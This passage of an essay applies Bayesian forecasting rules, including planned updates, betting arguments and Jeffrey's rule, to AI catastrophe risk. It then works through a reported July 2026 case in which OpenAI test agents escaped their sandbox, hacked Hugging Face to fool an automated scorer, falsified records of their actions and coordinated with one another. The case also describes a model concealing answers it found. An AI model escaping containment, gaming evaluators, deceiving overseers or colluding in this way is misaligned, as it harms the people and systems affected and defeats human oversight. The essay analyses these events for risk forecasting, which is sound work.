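| Event | Sceptics: chance of it | Sceptics: risk with it / without | Concerned: chance of it | Concerned: risk with it / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A warning shot | 3% | 0.25% / 0.10% | 17% | 32% / 22% |
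| Shutdown of a power-seeking AI | 5% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 30% | 30% / 17.8% |
| Evaluators find that an AI can do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1.00% / 0.10% | 25% | 25% / 22.8% |

The exception is the pair of escalating disasters, which lowered the concerned group's median in one version of the question and raised it in the other. McCaslin and colleagues recruited their experts from the same pool, so differences between the people probably don't explain why those experts became more worried after a warning shot, but differences between the events might. A disaster with many deaths could provoke governments into acting, whereas AI systems that stop people from voting may weaken the institutions that would have to act. The difference could also be due to chance, since there were so few participants.

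Two months of discussion did little to bring the groups together. The question about evaluators in the last row was one of the best for narrowing the gap, yet knowing its answer would close only about 5% of it on average. Most of the questions resolve in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much being right about 2030 should increase trust in a group's forecast for 2100. McCaslin and colleagues would like to check in 2030 whether people update as they said they would. Until someone does, we don't know how well forecasters keep to a plan like this.

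### Why keep to the plan

A forecaster may write in her table that she will update to 10.59% if a particular case occurs, then feel that 10.59% is far too low when it does. Philosophers have given several arguments for keeping to the planned number anyway.

One is about betting. David Lewis devised it, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. Suppose a bookmaker knows that in the one-developer branch the forecaster will abandon her 10.59% and go to 15%. He offers her three trades:

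1. Today he pays her $10.59 for a ticket under which she owes him $100 if there is a catastrophe. If the one-developer branch doesn't happen, the ticket is void and she returns his money.
2. Today he sells her, for $1.06, a ticket that pays her $4.41 if the one-developer branch happens. She gives that branch a 24% chance, so she considers the price fair.
3. If the branch happens, he sells the first ticket back to her for $15, which she now considers fair.

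If the branch happens, she loses $4.41 on the first ticket and wins $4.41 on the second, so she is down the $1.06 she paid for the second ticket. If it doesn't happen, the first ticket is void and the second is worthless, so she is again down $1.06. She was certain to lose, even though every bet she accepted seemed fair to her at the time. If she were going to drop below 10.59% instead, the bookmaker could reverse the trades. A bookmaker who knows no more than she does can't guarantee a loss for someone who sticks to her plan.

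(Nobody would collect winnings after a real catastrophe. The money is only a way to make the inconsistency visible.)

The argument works only if the bookmaker knows beforehand which way she will stray from her plan. He can't exploit someone who might depart from it in either direction for reasons nobody can foresee. The argument also can't show which of the two numbers is mistaken. Carlsmith has a simpler example in which the mistake is in the plan. A man expects to put the chance of doom at 20% if a frighteningly capable model appears, so he agrees that, if it does, he will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 if doom occurs. The model appears, he finds himself at 50%, and he must now sell for $30 a ticket he values at $50. Carlsmith concludes that the man should have planned for 50%.

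Hilary Greaves and David Wallace argued in 2006 from accuracy instead of money. One way to measure accuracy is to penalise a forecast by the square of its distance from the truth, where a catastrophe counts as 1 and its absence as 0. Given her probabilities today, the forecaster expects an average penalty of 0.0947 in the one-developer branch if she holds the planned 10.59% there. Any other number adds the square of its distance from 10.59%. Going to 15% adds only 0.002, while going to 30% adds 0.038 and makes the penalty 40% larger. Greaves and Wallace proved that the planned number has the best expected score under every scoring rule in a broad class, those under which people always expect their own current forecast to score better than any other.

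This argument seems to me the most useful, because it measures how much a forecaster loses by departing from the rule. Half a percentage point isn't worth agonising over. But the calculation uses today's probabilities, so it can't help someone who later discovers that those probabilities were foolish.

Under Bas van Fraassen's *reflection principle* (1984), if you suppose that your forecast tomorrow will be *r*, your forecast today on that supposition should also be *r*. A forecaster who is sure that she will forecast 15% if only one developer changes its behaviour should write 15% in that row now.

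A forecaster shouldn't adopt now the estimate she expects to hold later if she expects to be unreasonable by then. Carlsmith's example is a person with a fear of flying who knows that he will think a crash far more likely once he is on board. He shouldn't adopt that estimate while he is still at home. The forecaster should defer to her later estimate only if she expects to have learned more by then and to be thinking at least as well.

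The choice between planning and improvising depends mainly on whether that is true after an AI incident. Carlsmith mostly trusts his later self, who will have more data and will be looking at the real thing. He worries that danger feels unreal from a distance, so a number chosen in a calm hour may be too low. He also insists that if his later self looks at a powerful AI and feels relieved, his present self should take that relief as seriously as fear. The previous section's evidence suggests a different worry, that people close to the event will give too much weight to a vivid story and too little to a dull report.

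The forecaster can guard against both while she is writing the table. For each row, she should imagine the branch in detail, down to the front page of the newspaper, and ask how worried she would be and whether that much worry would be justified. Carlsmith finds that his concern swings from day to day, and Grace has suggested to him that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, so it is sensible to fill in the numbers on several days and average them.

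### Where the plan will not fit

The 10.59% forecast for the one-developer branch is an average over everything that might turn out to be true in that branch, and some of those things matter more than the response does. If investigators trace the incident to the shared weakness, the forecast should be 16.76%. If they trace it to a weakness at that developer alone, it should be 7.16%, which is lower than today's forecast. The forecaster can foresee both findings, so she should add both numbers to the table now. Real incidents also come with details she can't foresee, and Bayes' rule requires her to update on those too instead of keeping the number in the table.

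New hypotheses are a bigger problem. Suppose the investigation finds that agents from two different developers had been helping each other. The forecaster's model has a shared weakness or no shared weakness, and cooperation between rival companies' agents isn't in it. She can make room by giving the new idea, say, a 10% chance and shrinking the old ones to fit. If she thinks a catastrophe has a 30% chance when such cooperation is possible, the one-developer forecast becomes:

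(0.9 × 10.59%) + (0.1 × 30%) = 12.53%

She can't derive the 10% from a theorem. She could have reserved a few per cent beforehand for "something I haven't thought of", although it is hard to say how likely an incident would be under a hypothesis that nobody has stated. Still, the reserve would give her a number to compare the 10% with. If she had set aside 5%, raising it to 10% would imply that what happened is about twice as likely under the new idea as under the old ones, and she can ask herself whether she believes that.

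Then there is doubtful evidence. The branches assume that she knows whether an incident has happened, but early reports are often wrong. Richard Jeffrey's rule, from 1965, covers this case: work out the forecast under each possibility, then average the results using your current confidence in each. Suppose that in the last week of a quiet year a newspaper reports an incident, and she is 70% sure that the report is true and meets her definition. Nobody has responded yet, so the two forecasts are 10.46% and 7.91%:

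(0.7 × 10.46%) + (0.3 × 7.91%) = 9.70%

Her original 8.93% comes from the same formula, with 40% in place of 70%. The rule assumes that the report matters only as evidence of whether the incident happened. If the newspaper also reveals that the developer tried to hide the incident, that is separate evidence and needs its own update.

Jeffrey's rule can also help with responses. If a developer announces a change, and the forecaster is 80% sure it is real and expects nobody else to respond, her forecast is 80% of the way from 11.68% to 10.59%, which is 10.81%.

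The last difficulty is that forecasters may classify events to suit the conclusion they want. A forecaster who has said in public that a serious incident would raise her forecast may decide that this one wasn't serious. One who wants to warn people may count a trivial event as an incident, or dismiss a real safeguard as public relations. Strict definitions make this harder but don't prevent it. It would help more to have someone else judge which branch applies, preferably someone who doesn't know which forecast goes with it. If the judge can't decide, the forecaster can treat the case as doubtful evidence and average the forecasts in the two rows.

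### Departing from the rule, and keeping a record

The forecaster should also depart from the table if she finds an error in it. Carlsmith soon more than doubled his 5% estimate, though by his own bound he should have given that less than a 50% chance. Perhaps the evidence had changed that much, but he is also content to say "oops" and move on. He warns against holding a new estimate down just to look consistent with an old one.

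He also makes fun of applying the bound to numbers that nobody thought about. In an imaginary dialogue, someone demands to know the probability that the next president will be a potato. The other person says one in 10⁵⁰, then changes it to one in 10⁴⁰, and is told that a ten-billion-fold increase should have been practically impossible. A table that took several days to write deserves to be taken more seriously than a number given under that kind of pressure, which was never a plan.

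The forecaster can test a reason for departing from the table by imagining that someone had told her about it while she was writing the table. If she would have written a different number, she should use that number now, and otherwise she should keep the planned one. Horror at the incident, larger updates by other forecasters, and a feeling that the planned number is wrong are not good reasons to depart from the table.

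She should make the change openly and keep the planned number beside the new one. An entry for the invented case of the cooperating agents might read:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Branch | Incident, one developer responded |
| Planned forecast | 10.59% |
| Forecast held | 12.53% |
| Reason | Agents from two developers helped each other, which the model did not include |
| Estimates behind the change | 10% chance that such cooperation is possible in general, and a 30% chance of a catastrophe if it is |
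| What would reverse it | Outside researchers try to reproduce the cooperation and fail |
| Next review | When they publish, or in three months |

With both numbers on record, she can later check whether departing from the table improves her forecasts. As with the test of movement and uncertainty, she will need a few dozen questions that resolve soon. For each, she writes a small table in advance, records her actual forecast when the news comes, and scores both the planned and actual forecasts against the outcome. If the planned forecasts score better, she should make fewer exceptions. If the actual forecasts score better, her judgement in the moment is better than she thought, and she should build the reasons for departing that helped into the next table.

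## The rule applied to the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. The agents ran on an unreleased model and on GPT-5.6 Sol, and they were not supposed to have internet access. They got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and tools. Hugging Face reported the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI realised only several days later that its own agents were responsible, according to Scott Alexander's *The Hugging Face Incident* on Astral Codex Ten.

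According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research reported in late August that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information that would help them fool an automated scorer. Most people had at first assumed that the agents attacked to get the answers to their test. The agents had already worked out how to get the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got them. Agents also falsified records of what they had done, and some ended their own runs early to help the group. The investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human, but none of these agents did so.

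Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, points out in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. He adds that a more capable, equally misaligned group of agents could have caused a catastrophe.

### Whether the breach counts as an incident

The forecaster's written rule counted an event as an incident only if an AI system killed someone, did more than $100 million of damage, or took control of computers at an essential service. The breach met none of these conditions. Under a literal reading of the rule, 2026 will count as a year without an incident unless another event qualifies, and her forecast for the following year will fall to 7.91%.

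The breach fits the rule's purpose but not its wording. If somebody had described the breach to the forecaster in January, she would presumably have written a definition that covered it. She should therefore count it now and record that she has changed the definition. She should also keep the 7.91% on file beside her new number, because if she widens the definition whenever the news is frightening and never narrows it, her forecasts will rise over time whatever happens.

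The rule's definitions and numbers date from after the breach, so applying them here illustrates the method but does not test it. A test would need a table that someone published before July 2026, a record of that person's later forecasts, and outcomes to score them against.

### What the developers said and did

The five developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (which some reports call SpaceXAI). The next table lists their conduct by the date it became public. It draws on the companies' announcements, *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) and *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model.

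| Became public | Developer | Statements and disclosures | Changes in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late July | OpenAI | Chief executive Sam Altman says the world may have to pace AI development | Pauses training and shuts down the unreleased model |
| Late July | Google, Meta, xAI | The heads of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are not among the first signatories of the letter *Pacing the Frontier* | — |
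| 30 July | Anthropic | Its models hacked three organisations during tests | Has halted cyber evaluations since 23 July |
| Early August | Meta | One of its models hacked another company during a test | — |
| 18 August | OpenAI | — | Has paused training aimed at deployment for two weeks, and is still holding back its largest planned run |
| Late August | OpenAI | Publishes a report on the breach | Starts changing its research systems, testing and monitoring |
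| 31 August | Anthropic | — | Has paused its riskier training environments for several weeks |
| 12 September | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI | Endorse a slower pace of development | — |
| September | Google | Its Gemini model hacked three companies in May | Has changed the tests concerned |
| Late September | OpenAI | Its agents had used US government websites in unexpected ways | Pauses training of its most capable models, and delays the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |
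| 15 October | Anthropic | — | Gives a team from METR access like an employee's |
| 23 October | OpenAI | — | Resumed training on 1 October, with internet access blocked |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Proposes federal legislation | Delays pretraining its next model until at least January, and adds an experimental 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones |
| 30 November | OpenAI | Proposes limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence | — |

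People often hear of events weeks after they happen. Anthropic disclosed its halted cyber evaluations after only a week, but its pause in its riskier training environments took longer to become public. On 18 August, an outsider would have counted one developer that had interrupted training, when there were probably two.

The end of a response can be just as hard to see. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, eleven days after it had stopped, but did not announce this until 23 October. During those three weeks, anyone who lowered a forecast because OpenAI had paused was lowering it too much.

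The general impression in mid-August that the industry was slowing down was misleading. On 19 August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the industry to a motor race under a caution flag, though he noted that no developer had formally agreed to slow down. METR later found that Anthropic had completed training runs of three unreleased models in July, in August to September and in September to October, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. Anthropic had paused some of its training environments, but it was still building more capable models.

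### The branch on four dates

A forecaster who followed the news could have assigned the case to a branch on any of these dates, but which branch depends on how strictly she defines a response. The written rule required a change that an outside auditor had examined and that would stay in force throughout the following year. Under a looser rule, she would count any real change, but not a statement, and assume that it halves the developer's risk.

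| Date | What the public knew | Forecast, loose rule | Forecast, strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI's agents had carried out the breach | 10.46% | 10.46% |
| 18 August | OpenAI had paused some training, and Anthropic had halted some tests | 9.94% | 10.54% |
| 31 August | OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some training | 9.48% | 10.58% |
| 30 September | The same, plus a second pause at OpenAI and many statements | 9.48% | 10.69% |

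The first row is the planned forecast for a year in which an incident has happened and nobody has responded yet. Under the loose rule, the forecaster switches on 18 August to the figure she planned for when one developer has responded and the others still might. She leaves out Anthropic's halted tests at this point because they don't affect its training. From 31 August she counts two developers, which gives 9.48% if no more follow.

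Under the strict rule, nothing qualified on any of the four dates, so the forecast rises slowly as 31 December approaches. The figures are based on an initial 70% chance of a qualifying response by that date, equally likely to come on any day. By 30 September that chance has fallen to 57%. If the year ends without a qualifying response, her forecast will be 11.68%.

Both versions stay above the 8.93% she held in January. The disagreement over what counts as a response affects only the size of the increase, which ranges from about half a point to nearly two points.

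The strict figures are closer to the truth, because the loose ones are based on the assumption that every change halves a developer's risk for the whole of the next year. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about two weeks and eleven days, and both were over by October, so they don't directly reduce the risk in 2027. The security work OpenAI did in the meantime could have a lasting effect. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying that it set teams of agents to break out of its own research environments, found that they could reach the live internet, and repaired the weaknesses they had used. That sounds like a real improvement, but an outsider can't yet tell how large it is. On 22 October METR and Redwood reported several new vulnerabilities from a pilot review earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times,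 OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes.

By December the best candidate for a qualifying response was at Anthropic, which had not had the incident. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work inside the company and would publish its risk assessments. The arrangement is meant to last and includes outsiders by design. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the developers have not given evaluators everything they promised, because access to a company's secrets turned out to be expensive and awkward. If the forecaster counts only this arrangement and assumes that it halves Anthropic's risk, she ends the year at 10.59%. Halving is a generous assumption, because the arrangement mainly lets outsiders see what is happening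 inside the company.

The effect of the delay announced on 30 November is easier to estimate. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that it will last six weeks or more, from November to January. If it halved the company's risk for six weeks, it would lower the five-developer forecast by 0.13 points. The reduction may be smaller, since UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continues during the delay and will make up for part of it. It could also be larger, because Anthropic says that it will extend the delay if its security is not good enough by January, and it is moving staff from improving capabilities to safety. They could keep lowering the risk long after the delay ends.

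### Following another developer, or reacting to one's own accident

Several developers changed something after July, but most of them had also just discovered accidents of their own. They may have been reacting to those, so their changes don't show that developers learn from each other's accidents.

| Change | What seems to have prompted it | Evidence of spread? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses in July and August | The Hugging Face breach | No, the breach was its own |
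| Anthropic's halted evaluations | Its own three break-ins, which it looked for after OpenAI's disclosure | Partly: the search was, the halt less so |
| Google's changes to its tests | Its own break-ins in May | Hardly |
| OpenAI's pause in September | A second escape at OpenAI | No |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | The Hugging Face breach and the speed of AI progress, by Amodei's account | Yes |
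| Anthropic's delayed pretraining | No incident, according to Amodei | Probably, but the link is loose |

The reason a developer became safer does not affect next year's forecast. Anthropic's risk falls by the same amount whether it was responding to its own accident or to OpenAI's. But the reason does help predict what the remaining developers will do and how developers will respond to the next incident. If companies change only after their own accidents, the forecaster should expect little change from a developer that has not had one.

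The clearest case of spread is Amodei's essay of 12 September. He argues for slowing down because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because of the Hugging Face breach. He warns against dismissing the breach as one company's failure and says that every frontier developer should act as if it had happened to them. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, had said much the same on social media two weeks earlier. This is the opposite of what Uber's rivals did after Tempe. But Anthropic is also the developer one would most expect to respond this way, so its response is weaker evidence about Meta or xAI.

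OpenAI then followed Anthropic's promise with a similar commitment to embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei offers an explanation for this kind of spread. He says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that other companies then take far more interest in it. Amodei has an obvious interest in believing this, and a commitment is easier to copy than a practice. But his account describes a way one developer's change could reach others without an accident or a law.

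The record by December is mixed when compared with the earlier ranges for spread. At least one rival made a cheap or temporary change within three months, which was likely under the top range (50–85%). The one-year period for a rival to make a costly and lasting change runs until July 2027. Anthropic's delay is costly but temporary, while its embedded evaluators may last but cost much less. There is no sign in the table of conduct that nearly all the rivals are about to follow.

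A voluntary change may also reveal what a developer knows. OpenAI's first pause reveals little, since Hugging Face had already gone public and almost any company would have done something. Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, thinks the pause does weaken the rumour that the incident was invented as marketing, because a company would not do that if it meant interrupting its own training. He adds that he will take this back if OpenAI turns out to have needed to rearrange its computers anyway. Anthropic's delay in November is harder to explain by outside pressure, so it is better evidence that people inside the company are worried. Amodei says that no incident or credible suspicion of one prompted it. They may be worried about the speed of their own progress, which would be evidence about a different danger from the one in the forecaster's model.

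### What the disclosures say about a shared weakness

The break-ins by models from Anthropic, Meta and Google all happened in one contractor's tests, so they are better evidence about the models than about each developer's control of its tests. The forecaster still needs to decide what the developers might have in common.

Alexander suggests that the weakness comes from how agents are trained. Early language models learned to predict text, and in practice they mostly imitated people. Companies then wanted agents that could complete long tasks, so they added training that rewards success at coding, hacking and similar work. He thinks this second stage gives a model something like a goal of succeeding at its task, whether or not its makers would accept the methods. All the leading developers train agents in roughly this way, so if he is right, they almost certainly share the weakness.

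He also describes an earlier case at Anthropic in which Claude Mythos, without needing to attack anybody, came across the answers to a test it was taking on a badly configured machine. Anthropic happened to be trying out a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and its output showed the model working out how to hide what it had found. The UK's AI Security Institute has more systematic evidence. In one of its studies of hacking tests, every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, Platformer reports.

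Other developers' incidents provide less evidence of the parts of the breach that frightened people most. Amodei calls those incidents similar but less severe. OpenAI's supervision had also failed in ways that may be unique to it. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, writes that the company had trained models for months while they had access to what was effectively a shared message board, and that it noticed only after the breach. Other developers may have no such board, or may not have looked for one.

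The forecaster's model combines two hypotheses into one. The first is that models from every developer cheat when cheating helps. This was already close to certain before July, so the breach adds hardly any evidence for it. The second is that models from every developer would, in large groups, organise themselves against the people supervising them. She might reasonably have given this one a prior of a third, and the institute's finding is only weak evidence for it. Suppose the probability that every developer's models cheat is 95% if the second weakness is shared and 70% if it is not. The likelihood ratio is then 1.36, and the probability that the weakness is shared rises from 50% to 58%. Her forecast rises from 11.68% to 12.71% if no developer has responded, or from 9.48% to 10.32% if two developers have halved their risk.

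If outside researchers ran large groups of agents from Google, Anthropic and xAI under the same conditions as OpenAI's agents and saw the same cooperation, that would justify a much larger update. Failing to reproduce the cooperation would be nearly as informative.

### A question that asked for several developers

Before the breach, the AI researcher Leo Gao wrote a question close to the forecaster's own, *Will there be a warning shot before October 20, 2026?*, on the play-money prediction market Manifold. It resolves yes only if a single event leads several major AI organisations to change direction sharply and put much more effort into alignment. The cumulative effect of smaller events does not count, and neither does an event that changes only one organisation. The market probability was 18% in December 2025.

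That figure combines the chance of an incident with the chance that the response spreads. If traders put the chance of an incident at about 40%, as in the running example, then 18% implies a 45% chance that several organisations would change course after one. This is at the top of the range suggested earlier for a costly and lasting change by even one rival.

The Hugging Face breach is an awkward case for the criteria, which require at least two of the organisations that change to be among OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta AI Research, Google, Microsoft and BAAI (a Chinese research institute). Anthropic, the developer that most visibly followed OpenAI, is not on that list. OpenAI would presumably count, but at least one other listed organisation would also have to change.

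Google DeepMind's endorsement of a slower pace is the obvious candidate. Under the criteria, a public statement counts if it calls the event a warning shot, or something similar, and announces a shift in priorities, so statements count more easily than they do under the forecaster's rule. DeepMind and Google are also listed separately, although Google owns DeepMind, so a single company's change could arguably fill two places. But endorsing a slower pace is not the same as changing direction, and the endorsement is hard to trace to one event because it came in September, after several other disclosures and alongside Amodei's worry about the speed of progress.

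Based on events up to 20 October, "no" looks like the better answer. But Gao reserved the right to decide ambiguous cases himself, and if he gave more weight to the spirit of the question, he could defend "yes" by pointing to Anthropic. A forecaster who had copied the market's criteria into her own rule would have faced the same ambiguity, which is a reason to define the group of developers by size or capability rather than by name.

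### Cowen's three updates and Alexander's answer

The economist Tyler Cowen set out the forecaster's problem in a few lines. Marginal Revolution's *The optimal Bayesian update?* lists three ways to react to the breach:

- It happened sooner than he expected and was more dramatic, so he should worry more.
- A less advanced Chinese model seems to have done well in the defence, so he should worry less.
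- As far as anyone could tell, nobody was harmed, so he should worry less.

He concludes that the net effect is indeterminate, and complains that few people pay attention to the second and third points.

The second point is probably factually wrong. According to Alexander, the attack on Hugging Face succeeded completely, and the company used the Chinese model afterwards to analyse its records and work out what had happened. The model explained some of the technical details but did not identify the attacker. This was useful, but it is not evidence that defenders can stop such an attack.

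Alexander mocks the third point with analogies. If a doctor says you have cancer and your first symptom is a mild cough, the mildness of the cough should not reassure you. Nor should it have reassured anyone at Pearl Harbor if the first bomb had hit an empty part of a ship. In such cases people already know how bad the danger can get, so the first example shows them that the danger is real, but they learn very little from how mild it was.

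Cowen is right about cancer, where doctors have seen millions of cases. Nobody has a comparable record for AI agents that escape their tests, so the lack of harm must be some evidence, as it is for any near miss. It is weak evidence, because the agents were trying to fool a scorer and harming people would not have helped them. Suppose a first incident has an 80% chance of being harmless if the developers share a weakness and a 90% chance if they don't. Learning that it was harmless then lowers the forecast from 11.68% to 11.28%. Cowen's list is good, but with rough numbers attached, its first point easily outweighs the other two.

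How much the first point matters depends on what a person expected, and Alexander expected this. His main claim is that nothing about the breach was new in principle. Models had been cheating on tests for years and had recently become as good at hacking as the best people, and the breach combined the two. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* supports this claim with other signs from the months before, including JadePuffer, which the security company Sysdig described on 1 July as apparently the first documented attacker to run its ransomware operation with AI from beginning to end. Alexander also lists several things that make the breach look less alarming, including that OpenAI had switched off some of the model's usual restraints for the test and may have set up the environment badly.

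Updating on the breach can be reasonable, though Alexander says he finds it hard to imagine the outlook of people who did. Someone who thought a breach had a 10% chance with a shared weakness and a 1% chance without it should now be much more confident that the weakness exists. Likewise, if Alexander was 95% sure of a breach by the end of 2026, a year without one should have reassured him a good deal, and it is fair to ask whether it would have.

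### How forecasts moved

The clearest published change in a forecast was a fall in estimated risk, caused by an open letter. After the letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared in late July, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wrote that it had made him significantly more optimistic that the world would adopt one of his group's better plans. Alexander reckoned that this raised Kokotajlo's estimate of humanity's chance of survival by a single-digit number of percentage points, and agreed with him. Both had expected something like the breach, so they learned little about AI from it and learned mainly from how people reacted. The worried participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' exercise may have reasoned similarly.

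The letter was still only a statement. Four months later, Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland said Anthropic's delay and proposals were a step in the right direction but did not go far enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, and therefore an agreement with China. In August, forecasters at Sentinel, a group that tracks global risks, gave a 5.2% chance that the US Senate would pause frontier AI development before 2029 without a treaty with China, and 19% with one.

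People who had been less worried beforehand moved the other way, mostly without giving numbers. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is by someone who works for an organisation focused on AI safety. The writer had put the chance of doom at 5–15%, on what the post calls a purely emotional basis, and had thought it ridiculous that an AI would try to escape during a test. The post describes a serious loss of control as the default outcome, though one that society will more likely than not avoid. It gives no new percentage.

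Some of this looks like the effect of a vivid story, and the writer acknowledges that the vividness of the breach removed a prior that had been acting as an emotional buffer. Removing a sound prior is base-rate neglect, but this prior included a specific prediction that models would not do this kind of thing, and the prediction failed. The writer also had a separate reason for concern, because the companies seemed more reckless than expected. A large update was probably justified, although without a number nobody can tell whether it was too large.

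Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote that the breach felt like more than 50% of the way to a full AI takeover. This figure describes how far the agents' behaviour had progressed and is not a probability. She also thought agents would probably be able to set up a lasting, hidden operation inside an AI company within six months, a more useful claim because it has a date. In September, Amodei similarly worried that a group of agents like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. It should be possible to assess both claims, at least partly, by the autumn of 2027.

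Public forecasting sites are of limited help. On 9 September, Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027* (2026) stood at 7% on whether it would be confirmed by the end of the year that the agents had copied any of OpenAI's model weights out of the company. The chance that they had done so at all must be at least as high, since it could have happened without being confirmed in time. Only 14 people had forecast, and a single reading can't show which way opinion was moving.

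*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, provides a good baseline for experts because it surveyed its panel just before the breach, between 19 May and 10 June. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The breach falls far short of that threshold. The median expert also gave a 2% chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. The institute planned to ask about the benefits of AI in its next survey, so measuring the effect of the breach would require asking the panel the same risk questions again.

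Even with a repeat survey, it would be hard to isolate the breach's effect on forecasts, because other evidence arrived during the same months. On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that the assessment led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. He changed his own forecast only slightly, because he had already made his large updates.

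For a forecast that runs to 2100, this could easily matter more than the breach. Suppose someone accepts the institute's estimates of 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress, and ignores anything in between. Raising the chance of rapid progress from 30% to 50% would raise the overall forecast from 4.4% to 6%, an increase of more than a third. The breach raised the five-developer forecast from 8.93% to 10.46%, an increase of about a sixth.
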